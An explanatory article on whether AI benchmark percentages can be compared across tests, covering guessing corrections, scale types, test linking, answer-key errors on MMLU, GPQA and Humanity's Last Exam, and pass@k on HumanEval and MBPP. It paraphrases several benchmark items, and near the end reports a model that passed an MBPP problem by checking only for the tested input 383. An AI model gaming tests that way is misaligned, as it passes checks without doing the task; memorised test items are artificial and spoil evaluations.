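# Can AI benchmark scores be compared across domains, and do they measure general intelligence?

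## What a percentage score says, and what comparing two of them requires

Researchers and companies mostly report progress in artificial intelligence as percentage scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Most benchmarks in the news test large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. The tasks on these benchmarks range from school arithmetic to medical exams and fixing faulty software. The scores influence research and marketing, and they help determine which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act.

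Many readers also take the scores together as a record of how capable or intelligent AI has become. That reading is valid only if percentages from different tests fit on one scale and that scale measures general intelligence. Researchers in educational testing have worked on both problems for more than a century, and most of the tools below come from their work.

A score is the share of items in one set that one model passed in one harness. An item is a single question or task. The harness is everything around the model during the test, including the software, the tools, the wording of the prompt, and the number of tokens (word fragments) the model may use. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, as an example. The benchmark is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, but it scores models on whether their answers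 to short word problems exactly match the stored ones. A model that reasons well can therefore fail by writing its answer in the wrong form. About a fifth of the 445 benchmarks the paper reviews require a particular output format, which some models have difficulty producing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites studies in which paraphrasing, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically.

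A percentage score is easiest to interpret when the test items are a random sample from a written list. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the example of a teacher who dictates 100 words picked at random from a spelling list of 1,000. A pupil who spells 85 correctly can probably spell about 850 of the 1,000. Few AI benchmarks work like this. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling, while 12.3% took all their items from datasets that were easy to get. They give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model does with larger numbers.

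Even with perfect sampling, a model's score varies by chance. If a model's true rate of correct answers is 60%, its score on 100 random items will usually fall within about ten points of that, and on 1,000 items within about three. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Why 60% here is not 60% there

A percentage score depends on how hard the items are. If a model passes 60 of 100 items, replacing 20 easy items it passes with 20 hard ones it fails lowers its score to 40%, even though the model hasn't changed. A test can't rank current models if they all score 0% or all score 100%, so benchmark builders adjust the difficulty to get scores in between. A score therefore partly reflects which models existed when the test was built.

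The human baseline matters as much. A score of 60% looks poor beside a baseline of 95% and remarkable beside one of 20%, and the baseline depends on whether specialists or members of the public took the test. Only about a third of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review included a human baseline.

Then there is the chance floor, the score that guessing alone would get. On four-option questions it is 25%. The traditional remedy, which Frary explains, takes the number of right answers R and subtracts W/(C − 1), where W is the number of wrong answers and C the number of options. The idea is that a test-taker who guesses blindly among four options gets one right for every three wrong, so each three wrong answers should cancel one lucky point. If nobody leaves a question blank, dividing by the number of items gives

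corrected score = (s − c) / (1 − c),

where s is the observed share correct and c the chance floor. For a model with 44% on a four-option exam this is (0.44 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 25%. In other words, a model that knew 25 answers in 100 and guessed the other 75 would pick up about 19 of them by luck and end at 44. Applied to a raw score of 60%, the formula gives 20% on a true-or-false test, 47% with four options and 56% with ten. With no options to choose from, it stays at 60%.

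The correction for guessing assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly, which Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called "usually totally implausible". In Frary's example, someone who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions, but can rule out one wrong option on each, will on average get 5 right and 10 wrong. The formula still gives that person 1⅔ points. Frary therefore calls the name "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer, and adds that the result does not estimate what the same person would score on a fill-in-the-blank test, because recognising an answer is easier than producing one. So the formula is useful for little more than making blind guessing score zero on average across tests with different numbers of options. It never changes the order of models on a single test.

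Errors in the answer key can also keep a model that answers every item correctly from scoring 100%. Eriksson and colleagues report mislabelled answers among the recurrent faults that earlier reviewers found in benchmarks across several fields. If 4 of the 100 items on a free-answer test have a wrong answer in the key, a flawless model scores 96%, and a model at 90% is six points below it rather than ten. A score above 96% would suggest contamination, the presence of a benchmark's items or answers in a model's training data, because a model is most likely to reproduce wrong answers if it has seen the key.

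### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Even after a tester has dealt with all of this, the meaning of a gap between two scores depends on the type of scale, and temperature is the standard way to explain the types. Ranking three baths by hand as cool, warm and hot gives an ordinal scale, which shows their order but not the sizes of the differences. Celsius is an interval scale. Going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero. In kelvins, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are about 283 and 293, a difference of about 3.5%.

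The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out this typology in 1946. As Moses (2025) explains in the handbook chapter *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, Stevens tied each type of scale to the statistics it permits. Medians require at least an ordinal scale, and means require at least an interval scale. The psychometrician Frederic Lord objected that statistics can be sensible even on football jersey numbers. If Stevens was right, averaging a model's gains over several benchmarks assumes that a point is worth the same on each.

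As a count of items passed, a percentage score is a ratio scale, since 40 passes are twice 20. As a measure of the ability behind the passes, testers often describe it as ordinal, Moses notes. A table of Stevens's scheme, reprinted in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores as ordinal, along with street numbers and the hardness of minerals, and standard scores as interval, with a question mark. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on AI measurement, gives an everyday example. If I get 6 out of 10 on our maths test and you get 4, nobody concludes that I am 50% better at maths. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who published their intelligence test in 1905, wrote that intellectual qualities cannot be laid on top of one another as lengths can, so their scale was really a classification, which practical needs led them to treat as a measure.

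### The logit

One popular fix is to convert percentages to logits, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The logit of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of passing. Going from 50% to 60% raises the logit from 0 to 0.41, and going from 90% to 95% raises it from 2.20 to 2.94. The second gain is half as large in percentage points but nearly twice as large in logits. This fits a common intuition, since going from 90% to 95% halves a model's failures, while going from 50% to 60% removes only a fifth of them.

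A better argument for the logit than intuition comes from the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, who proposed in 1960 that the logit of a person's chance of getting an item right equals the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. When we compare two people on the same item, the difficulty cancels, so the difference between their logits is the same on an easy item as on a hard one, as it should be on an interval scale. This holds only if the model fits, and Moses reports that Rasch's model fits real test data less well than looser models, for which interval properties are harder to defend. All these models belong to item response theory, which the Epoch Capabilities Index also uses.

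Other curves can reverse this comparison. Suppose a model passes a task if at least one of many independent attempts succeeds. Raising the pass rate from 50 to 60% then requires 32% more successful attempts on average, and raising it from 90 to 95% requires 30% more. By that measure, the first step is slightly larger. The percentages alone aren't enough to determine which curve is right.

The logit is very sensitive near the ends of the scale, where benchmarks are least trustworthy. In the earlier test with 4 bad items in 100, removing those items leaves the two models with 90 and 95 passes out of 96, and the logit gap between them grows from 0.75 to 1.85. At the low end, a raw 44% on a four-option exam has a logit of −0.24, which falls to −1.08 after correcting for guessing. Anyone charting scores in logits therefore has to settle the floor set by guessing and the ceiling set by bad items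 first.

### Linking one test to another

Linking means putting scores from different tests on one scale. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) begins with the example of temperature. A reader used to Fahrenheit might think 30 degrees Celsius is below freezing, but the conversion formula gives exactly 86 degrees Fahrenheit. Links between tests are never exact, because two tests, unlike two thermometers, usually don't measure quite the same thing.

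Testers need some overlap to build a link. They can have the same people take both tests, or they can use an anchor: one group takes tests A and C, another takes B and C, and the results on C reveal how far the groups differ in ability. What remains is the difference between A and B. The simplest conversion then matches averages and spreads:

score on B = mean of B + (spread of B / spread of A) × (score on A − mean of A).

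If the same group averages 50 on A with a standard deviation of 10, and 60 on B with a standard deviation of 5, then a 60 on A corresponds to a 65 on B.

The strongest kind of link between scores is equating, which lets a tester use either score in place of the other. Moses gives six requirements for it. The tests must measure the same construct (the ability in question) under the same conditions, and their reliability must be equal and high. Test-takers should have no reason to prefer one test over the other. The conversion between scores should be the same whichever group supplies the data, and it should work equally well in both directions. Moses treats these requirements as ideals that real tests approach. The tests that come close are alternate forms built to the same specifications, such as successive editions of the SAT, an American college admissions test.

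The formula can be applied even to tests of different abilities. One could align two columns of random numbers this way and get a conversion table with no predictive value. The psychometrician Neil Dorans therefore proposed publishing such a table only if the two tests correlate at 0.866 or more, the level at which knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other. Even tests of the same subject can fall short of this threshold. When Virginia changed from one commercial school test to another in 1997, the two eighth-grade mathematics tests correlated at 0.81, according to the National Research Council, and in some subjects the content differed so much that the state's experts saw no point in linking the scores.

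A conversion between scores on tests of different abilities holds at best for the population that supplied the data. In one published conversion between the SAT and its rival, the ACT, mathematics made up half of the SAT total but a quarter of the ACT total, so the right conversion differed between women and men, and between ethnic groups. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, proposed checking for this by computing the conversion separately for each subgroup and measuring how far the results differ.

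A link between two tests can also become less accurate over time. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores on the states' own tests rose somewhat more than scores on the national assessment. The National Research Council attributes this to teaching that shifted towards the state tests. Testers also link tests for successive school grades into one scale to measure growth, but the amount of growth they find depends on the method they use.

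The same AI model can take any number of benchmarks, and if each item starts afresh, fatigue and hints from earlier items don't affect its scores. Converting scores between benchmarks is still difficult because the population of test-takers consists of whichever models developers happened to release. A laboratory that trains heavily on programming can raise its model's score on one benchmark without changing its score on another, so a conversion based on last year's models may be wrong for this year's. A sequence of increasingly hard benchmarks, each replacing one that has reached saturation (the best models all score near the top), is a chain like the school grades.

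### What a common scale would measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. In Bean and colleagues' example, a model that does well on a benchmark with high construct validity for intelligence is in some sense intelligent, but if the validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. For evidence of validity, testers check whether the items cover the important parts of the ability, whether the scores predict performance elsewhere, and whether they correlate with other tests of the same ability and not with tests of something else. Of the 445 benchmarks in the review, 53.4% came with some evidence of this kind.

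How much validity a comparison needs depends on the claim. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes two steps, from the score to what the test measures, and from there to what people care about. The claim that model A is probably better than model B can be justified even if both steps are quite imprecise, but the claim that model A improved twice as much as model B requires both to be nearly exact.

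Benchmark scores can be comparable across domains without measuring general intelligence. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size and reading scores rise together, and a statistician could put both on one scale that fits the data quite well but mostly measures age. A common scale for AI benchmarks might likewise fit well and reflect the size of the models, or the effort that laboratories put into popular tests. Conversely, machines could have general intelligence even if tests could only rank them, not measure how far apart they are.

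## Knowledge exams: MMLU, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

Much of the reporting on what language models know has relied on three academic exams: MMLU from 2020, GPQA from 2023 and Humanity's Last Exam from 2025. The best models have scored above 90% on the first two, and on the third they have climbed from mostly under 10% to around 60% in about a year and a half. All three exams use a familiar format of short questions with one stored answer each, which should make their percentages easier to compare. But they differ in who chose the questions and how, and in which people, if any, were tested to set the human baseline.

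### MMLU

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* because models kept reaching human level on tests of everyday language within about a year of each test's release. They wanted questions that people have to study for. Undergraduate and graduate students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free sources on the web, including practice questions for American graduate-school and medical licensing exams. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The paper doesn't describe removing questions that models could already answer, so the difficulty depends mostly on the original exam writers.

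Every MMLU question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. In one law question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a sign telling trespassers to proceed at their own risk, drives up to a hermit's house, and is injured when an explosive charge goes off under the driveway. The model has to choose whether he can recover damages, and on what ground. The test harness shows the model up to five solved examples and then the question, and takes the letter from A to D that the model rates most probable as its answer.

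GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, averaged 43.9%, or about 25% after the correction for guessing. Without the solved examples it scored 37.7%. Its three smaller versions stayed within about a point of the score expected from guessing. GPT-3's scores on individual subjects ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained on other question-and-answer sets, did better than GPT-3, with an average of 48.9%.

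In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU. By January 2025 the best models scored above 90%, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave this as a reason for building a harder test.

MMLU has two human baselines, 55 points apart. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the expert baseline, 89.8%, without giving experts the test. They looked up results from the real exams behind the questions and used the 95th percentile, the score that beats 95% of candidates. For US medical licensing, that was around 87%. Where they could find no such figure, they made what they call "an educated guess". The expert baseline therefore combines 95th-percentile scores in medicine and some other subjects with guesses for the rest. If they had used the median candidate's score, the baseline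 would be lower and models would have passed it sooner. When MMLU was released, GPT-3 scored 9 points above the Mechanical Turk baseline and 46 points below the expert one.

A 2024 revision, MMLU-Pro, spread out the top models' scores again. It has over 12,000 questions with ten options each, which lowers the score expected from random guessing to about 10%. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, models typically score 16 to 33% lower on it than on MMLU, and a one-point gap between two versions of GPT-4 grew to nine. Fewer lucky guesses explain little of that drop. A score of 88% with four options becomes 84% after correcting for guessing, and a model with the same knowledge would still score about 86% with ten. Most of the drop must come from harder questions and more tempting wrong options. Converting scores between the two versions therefore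 takes a statistical link of the kind the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, not just the guessing formula. By early 2026 the fifteen best models on MMLU-Pro all scored between 87.0% and 91.2%, so the revision kept the top models' scores apart for about two years.

### GPQA

MMLU's questions came from the open web, so a patient person with a search engine could find many of the answers. David Rein and colleagues designed *GPQA* (2023), short for graduate-level Google-proof questions and answers, to prevent that. They wanted questions where a non-specialist supervisor could not easily tell whether an AI's answer was right.

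Paid contributors who had or were pursuing PhDs in biology, physics or chemistry wrote GPQA's four-option questions, each in their own specialty. A second expert from the same field answered each question and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and another expert answered the revised version. Three highly educated people from other fields then tried the question, spending over 30 minutes on average. They could search the web freely but not consult AI assistants. Writers earned bonuses when the experts got their question right and when the people from other fields got it wrong.

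In one of the published examples, a scientist injects a sperm from one species into the egg of another species with the same number of chromosomes, and the test-taker has to choose why the resulting embryo dies. One of the wrong options is that proteins on the egg's surface stop foreign sperm from binding. That is a real barrier between species and quick to find with a web search, but the injection has already bypassed it.

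The project produced 546 questions, of which 448 form the main set. Most reported scores come from a subset of 198 called GPQA Diamond. This subset includes only questions that both checking experts answered correctly (or got wrong but then recognised their own clear mistake) and that at most one of the three outsiders got right. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA in 2023, when random guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's o1 reached about 78% on the Diamond set in September 2024, and by August 2026 the best score was 94.6%, or about 187 of the 198 questions. With so few questions, chance can move a score of that size by about three points either way, so the test can't reliably distinguish a model at 93% from one at 95%. It is still in use, though some rival tests have been dropped. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news report, describes an independent index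 that moved towards business tasks but kept GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam.

GPQA's human baseline, unlike MMLU's, comes from people who answered the actual questions. On the full collection, experts scored 65%, or 74% after Rein and colleagues discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognised in retrospect, and outsiders scored 34%. On the Diamond set, the same people's scores are about 81% and 22%. The outsiders' 22% is lower than blind guessing would earn because of how the questions were selected. If every outsider had a 34% chance of answering each question correctly, keeping only the questions that at most one of three outsiders got right would lower their score to about 20%, with no change in their ability. The selection also raises the experts' score, since questions they missed were less likely to be kept.

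A fair baseline for the Diamond set needs experts who did not help choose its questions. OpenAI recruited its own PhD holders in September 2024, and they averaged 69.7%. The 78% scored by o1 was above that average but below the original experts' 81%, so the choice of baseline determined whether the model appeared to beat experts. The choice no longer matters at 94.6%, which is above every human figure for the test.

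### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam through an open call for questions. Nearly 1,000 people from over 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote them. Most of the contributors were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. A $500,000 prize pool and an offer of co-authorship helped attract them.

Humanity's Last Exam tested each submitted question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, before any reviewer saw it. A free-answer question went forward only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model answered correctly. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then worked on these with the writers in two rounds, and 2,500 questions made it into the public exam. The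 organisers keep a private set to check whether models have overfitted to the public one.

Multiple-choice questions with five or more options make up 24% of the exam. The rest require a short exact answer, which another AI model checks against the answer key, accepting equivalent forms such as a fraction instead of a decimal. Around 14% of the questions include an image. In one ecology question, the test-taker must say how many paired tendons a hummingbird's small oval bone supports, given that the bone is embedded in the attachment of a tail muscle.

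Someone who guessed on every multiple-choice question and left the others blank would expect to score at most about 5%. In the first results, from January 2025, GPT-4o (2.7%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4.1%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (4.6%) all scored lower than that. All three had been used to filter the questions, so the exam consists largely of questions they had already got wrong. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress. The filtering doesn't fully explain the low scores, since Grok 2 wasn't used in it and scored 3.0%.

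Because of the filter, a percentage on this exam is closer to a share of the knowledge that models lacked in late 2024 than to a share of all expert knowledge. If those models could answer 80% of the questions experts write, and the exam came from the other 20%, then a later model that scored 50% on the exam would answer 90% of the experts' questions. MMLU's questions weren't selected for being hard for models, and 50% on it was a mediocre score by 2022.

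The scores have since risen quickly, as the table shows.

| Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | full exam |
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | full exam |
| January 2025 | o3-mini (high) | 13.4% | text-only questions |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | about 25% | text-only questions |
| February 2026 | best on the public leaderboard | about 38% | without tools |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7% | with tools, developer's figure |
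| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 64.5% | with tools, developer's figure |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | independent run |

The Grok 4 figure comes from *ReThinker* (2026) and the leaderboard figure from *Watson & Holmes* (2026), two papers about other tests and methods. The developers' figures come from AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page that collects published scores, and the independent run is from Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. The rows do not form one series. Claude Fable 5 appears twice, nine points apart, and the most obvious difference is whether a model used tools such as web search. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* says that the official leaderboard leaves out tool use and that many people mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only part. Mixing those scores did little harm at first, since in January 2025 they differed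 by less than half a point for any one model. Tool use matters more. The organisers removed questions that a search engine could easily answer, but the exam still tests different abilities in a model that can run searches and calculations than in one that can't.

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. In February 2026, the public leaderboard, without tools, stood at 38%, while AI Stats listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.1%. The forecast was off by a few weeks or by much more, depending on which score is used.

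Nobody seems to have taken all of Humanity's Last Exam, alone or in a group. Phan and colleagues describe a gap between models and the "expert human frontier", but they give no human score. *ReThinker* puts the average accuracy of human experts above 90%, but cites no study next to the figure. Experts are unlikely to score that high, because when the organisers had expert reviewers check a sample of the questions, the reviewers disagreed with the official answer on an estimated 15.4% of them, even after the question's author had a chance to reply.

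### What "above the experts" can mean

The exam's range would make a human baseline hard to collect in any case. Its most common subjects include chess, classical ballet, immunology and poetry. Besides the hummingbird question, it includes one that requires a list of the closed syllables in a verse of Psalm 104, following recent research on how medieval scholars pronounced Biblical Hebrew. No one is an expert in all of these subjects, so anyone who compares a model with "experts" has to decide which experts answer which questions.

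Human expert scores on an exam depend heavily on whether each person sits the whole exam or each question goes to a specialist in its field and the answers are pooled. Suppose an exam covers 50 equally large fields, and each specialist scores 90% in their own field and 30% in every other. A specialist who sits the whole exam gets about 31%, while the pooled panel gets 90%. A model that scores 70% in every field would beat every individual specialist on the whole exam because of its breadth, but it would lose to the right specialist in each field.

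The baselines for MMLU and GPQA are both pooled, which makes them demanding. GPQA's experts answered questions in their own fields, whereas people from outside those fields scored only 34%, even with half an hour per question and full web access. So a model that scores 94.6% isn't ahead merely because it covers three sciences and each person covers one. But breadth may still help the model within each science. The question writers drew on their own specialties, and a chemist checking a question from another specialty in chemistry is partly an outsider too. A model trained on the literature of every specialty has an advantage there, without necessarily understanding any of them as well as the person who wrote the question.

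Another weakness of MMLU's pooled score is that a model can average above 89.8% across the 57 subjects while scoring well below the experts in a dozen of them. The subject scores would show this, but headlines rarely include them.

Phan and colleagues argue that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest artificial general intelligence or an ability to do research independently.

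### Wrong answers in the key

Scores on all three exams depend on the answer keys being right. Gema, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject, for unclear wording, missing or multiple right answers, and wrong keys. More than 9% of the sample had a fault. Their estimate for MMLU as a whole is lower, at 6.49%, because the sample gives small subjects as much weight as large ones. The rate was much higher in some subjects, such as virology, where 57% of the sampled questions had a fault and about a third had the wrong answer in the key. In one of these, the answer marked correct for preventing Ebola outbreaks is to send the American army to West Africa. Other questions had lost their context, such as one in econometrics that refers to an "equation 16" it doesn't include.

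Dropping the bad questions changed the order of the models in the subjects with the most bad questions. In virology, one of Meta's Llama 3.1 models rose from 16th place to a tie for first. That jump is less dramatic than it sounds, because only 43 clean virology questions remain and each is worth more than two percentage points. Bad questions can't explain the reported fall of an older version of GPT-4 from 91% to 43% on human sexuality. A model that missed 9% of all the questions could miss 57% of the clean ones only if fewer than one question in six was clean, and most were. Something else must have differed between the two runs, perhaps the way the software read the model's answers.

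A model that answered every valid MMLU question correctly but missed all the faulty ones would score 93.5%. If it matched the answer key on a quarter of the faulty ones by luck, it would score about 95%. The best models have scored above 90% since around the end of 2024, so they may be within a few points of the ceiling.

The AI Index published a much more alarming range, from 2% invalid questions in one benchmark to 42% in another. The figures come from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025). Truong and colleagues assumed that on a test of a single ability, models that pass one question should tend to pass the others too. They looked for questions that broke this pattern and had experts review the 50 most suspicious from each of nine benchmarks, so the results don't show how common invalid questions are in a whole benchmark. The AI Index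 also seems to have printed the counts as percentages. In GSM8K, the worst case, the experts confirmed 42 of the 50 questions as invalid, which is 84%. The AI Index chart shows the values 2, 2, 6, 6, 9, 23, 26, 31 and 42, but each of 50 questions is worth two percentage points, so 9, 23 and 31 cannot be percentages.

The experts reviewed only the questions most likely to be faulty, so even the corrected percentages don't give the share of faulty questions in whole benchmarks, but the counts do give a minimum. Experts confirmed 31 faulty questions among the 565 in a group of five MMLU subjects, so at least 5.5% of that group is faulty, which fits well with the estimate by Gema and colleagues. In GSM8K, an earlier audit had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, and Truong and colleagues found 16 more, bringing the total to about 10%. Many of the other problems they found in GSM8K were in the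 grading software, which rejected "$7.00" when the answer key had 7.

Wrong keys do more harm to strong models than to weak ones. A weak model sometimes picks the wrong stored answer by mistake and gets the point, while a strong model knows better and loses it. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this into a detector. They ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and fitted each question with a curve

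P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)),

where P is the chance that a model matches the key, θ the model's ability, b the question's difficulty, a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, c the floor and d the ceiling. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. They fitted every question twice, once with the ceiling d at 1 and once with it at 0, which makes the curve fall as ability rises. If the falling curve fitted better, they suspected the key. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% turned out to have a wrong label. The judge in this check was another AI model weighing the verdicts of several strong ones, so it could share their mistakes. Land and Bikel also found that errors outlive the exam they started in: faulty keys from MMLU-Pro reappear in later benchmarks whose makers copied its questions.

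The answer key for Humanity's Last Exam has been disputed more publicly than those for MMLU or GPQA. The organisers did not expect reviewers to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse argued that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Phan and colleagues then reviewed the biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and put the disagreement at about 18%. Much of the gap comes from the counting method, since their figure rises to 25% if a single dissenting reviewer is enough to mark a question. Some objections are dropped when several reviewers check a question and its author replies, for example because one reviewer knows of a decades-old paper that the others missed.

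The 15.4% estimate for the whole exam, mentioned above, comes from a second audit of 200 questions and has a margin of about five points either way. It suggests a practical ceiling of around 85%, so the best score of 64.7% would be about three quarters of what is achievable. These figures are rough because a disputed answer can still be right, and a model may know the same old paper as the question's author and so give the same answer. But a score of 80% may already be close to perfect, and if a model scores 95%, the most likely explanation will be contamination.

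Nobody has a comparable number for GPQA Diamond. Its answer key is better protected against errors than the others, because two experts had to agree with each answer or admit a clear mistake. On the full GPQA collection, experts disagreed with the key on 26% of questions even after their clear mistakes were excluded. Some of those disagreements come from the experts' ignorance and some from bad questions, in unknown proportions. Land and Bikel included GPQA Diamond in their study but treated its keys as correct, since judging them takes a specialist. The best model misses about 11 of the 198 questions, and specialists in each topic would have to check how many of those are hard and how many are flawed.

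## Short programming problems: HumanEval and rated contests

Programming benchmarks run the program a model writes and check the results, rather than comparing the program with a stored answer. Two programs without a line in common can therefore both be correct, and blind guessing scores almost nothing. Wrong answers in the key are a problem for exams like MMLU, but for short programming problems the bigger problem is having too few checks, which lets wrong programs pass.

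OpenAI introduced HumanEval, the best-known set of short programming problems, in 2021 along with Codex, a language model it had trained on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe 164 problems that they wrote by hand, because GitHub already held solutions to problems from many other sources. Each problem gives the opening line of a function (a small piece of program that takes an input and returns a result) and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. Hidden tests, 7.7 per problem on average, then check the function, and the model solves the problem only if the function passes them all.

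### One attempt or a hundred

The plainest score, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt passes, averaged over all the problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, that chance is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Chen and colleagues give Codex's success rate on three sample problems, and the formula shows what more attempts would do to each.

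| Problem | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number in a list | 90% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Add up the odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 84% | about 100% |
| Decode text scrambled in groups of three letters | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Average | 36% | 63% | 80% |

The model is the same in every column. Codex scored 28.8% on the full HumanEval benchmark with one attempt per problem, 46.8% with ten and 72.3% with a hundred (the paper's abstract gives 70.2% for a hundred attempts).

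Nobody knows p exactly, so Chen and colleagues had the model write 200 programs for each problem and calculated how often a random group of k would include a correct one. If 1 of the 200 programs is correct, a random group of 100 includes it 50% of the time. Putting p = 1/200 into the formula gives only 39%, and they show that this shortcut is biased.

A high pass@100 is useful only to someone who already has tests that can identify a correct program. A version of Codex with extra training scored 37.7% with one attempt and 77.5% when the hidden tests were used to pick from 100 attempts. Picking the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token resulted in a score of 44.5%.

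The number of attempts allowed also changes how models compare. In the scores that *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) collects, one version of Meta's Code Llama beats another by 62.2% to 41.5% with one attempt per problem (pass@1), but only by 95.4% to 93.5% with 100 attempts (pass@100). The ranking can also reverse. A smaller Code Llama model trails OpenAI's code-davinci-002 by 43.3% to 47.0% on pass@1 but leads it by 94.1% to 92.1% on pass@100.

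Google researchers released a similar benchmark, MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a month after HumanEval. It has 974 problems, each with three tests. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) reported that the largest model solved 59.6% of the problems it was tested on, counting a problem as solved if any of 80 attempts passed. Only about 17% of single attempts passed, which is the closer comparison to Codex's 28.8% on HumanEval.

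### More tests on the same problems

HumanEval scores rose quickly. On pass@1, code-davinci-002 reached 47%, GPT-4 reached 88.4% in 2023, and OpenAI's table in *simple-evals* lists o3-mini at 97.6%, or 160 of the 164 problems. CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark scores, now labels HumanEval saturated. IBM's *What is HumanEval?* points out that the problems are widely available and few enough for a model to memorise them all, so contamination may explain some of the rise.

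The scores were also too high because HumanEval had too few tests per problem. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to existing benchmarks. For each HumanEval problem, ChatGPT wrote about 30 tricky inputs, and a program then made many more by altering these slightly, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. EvalPlus runs the model's function and a reference solution on every input and compares the results. The added inputs raised the average number of tests per problem about 80-fold, to 764.

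In one problem, a function has to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's version sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't keep its order. It passed all the original tests but failed one of the new ones.

With the extra tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% on the same task descriptions. It solved about 20 fewer problems, and its failure rate doubled. The order of models also changed. ChatGPT had tied with one open model at 73.2% and beaten another at 71.3%, but with the extra tests it scored 63.4%, while they scored 64.6% and 67.1% respectively. The first model's lead over ChatGPT is only two problems, which proves little, but the second's is six.

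The choice of tests matters more than their number. Liu and colleagues also picked out a small set, averaging 16 tests per problem, that catches nearly as many wrong programs as the full 764. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on the small set, much closer to its score on the full set than to its original score. A HumanEval percentage is therefore the share of problems for which a model's program passed a particular set of tests. It tends to overstate the share of correct programs, whereas wrong answer keys in an exam understate what a strong model knows. In larger software projects, tests can also reject correct code.

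Liu and colleagues also found that 18 of the 164 reference solutions were wrong. One of these, a date checker, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets, an error that none of the original tests had exposed.

MBPP's tests also let some wrong solutions pass. Austin and colleagues wrote tougher tests for 50 of its problems, and the number their model solved fell from 33 to 29. In one case, the task was to write a function that recognises Woodall numbers, a rare kind of whole number. The prompt showed all three tests, and only one used a Woodall number, 383. The model wrote a function that checked whether the input was 383. According to *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), EvalPlus now gives MBPP problems 105 tests on average instead of three.

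### The missing human baseline

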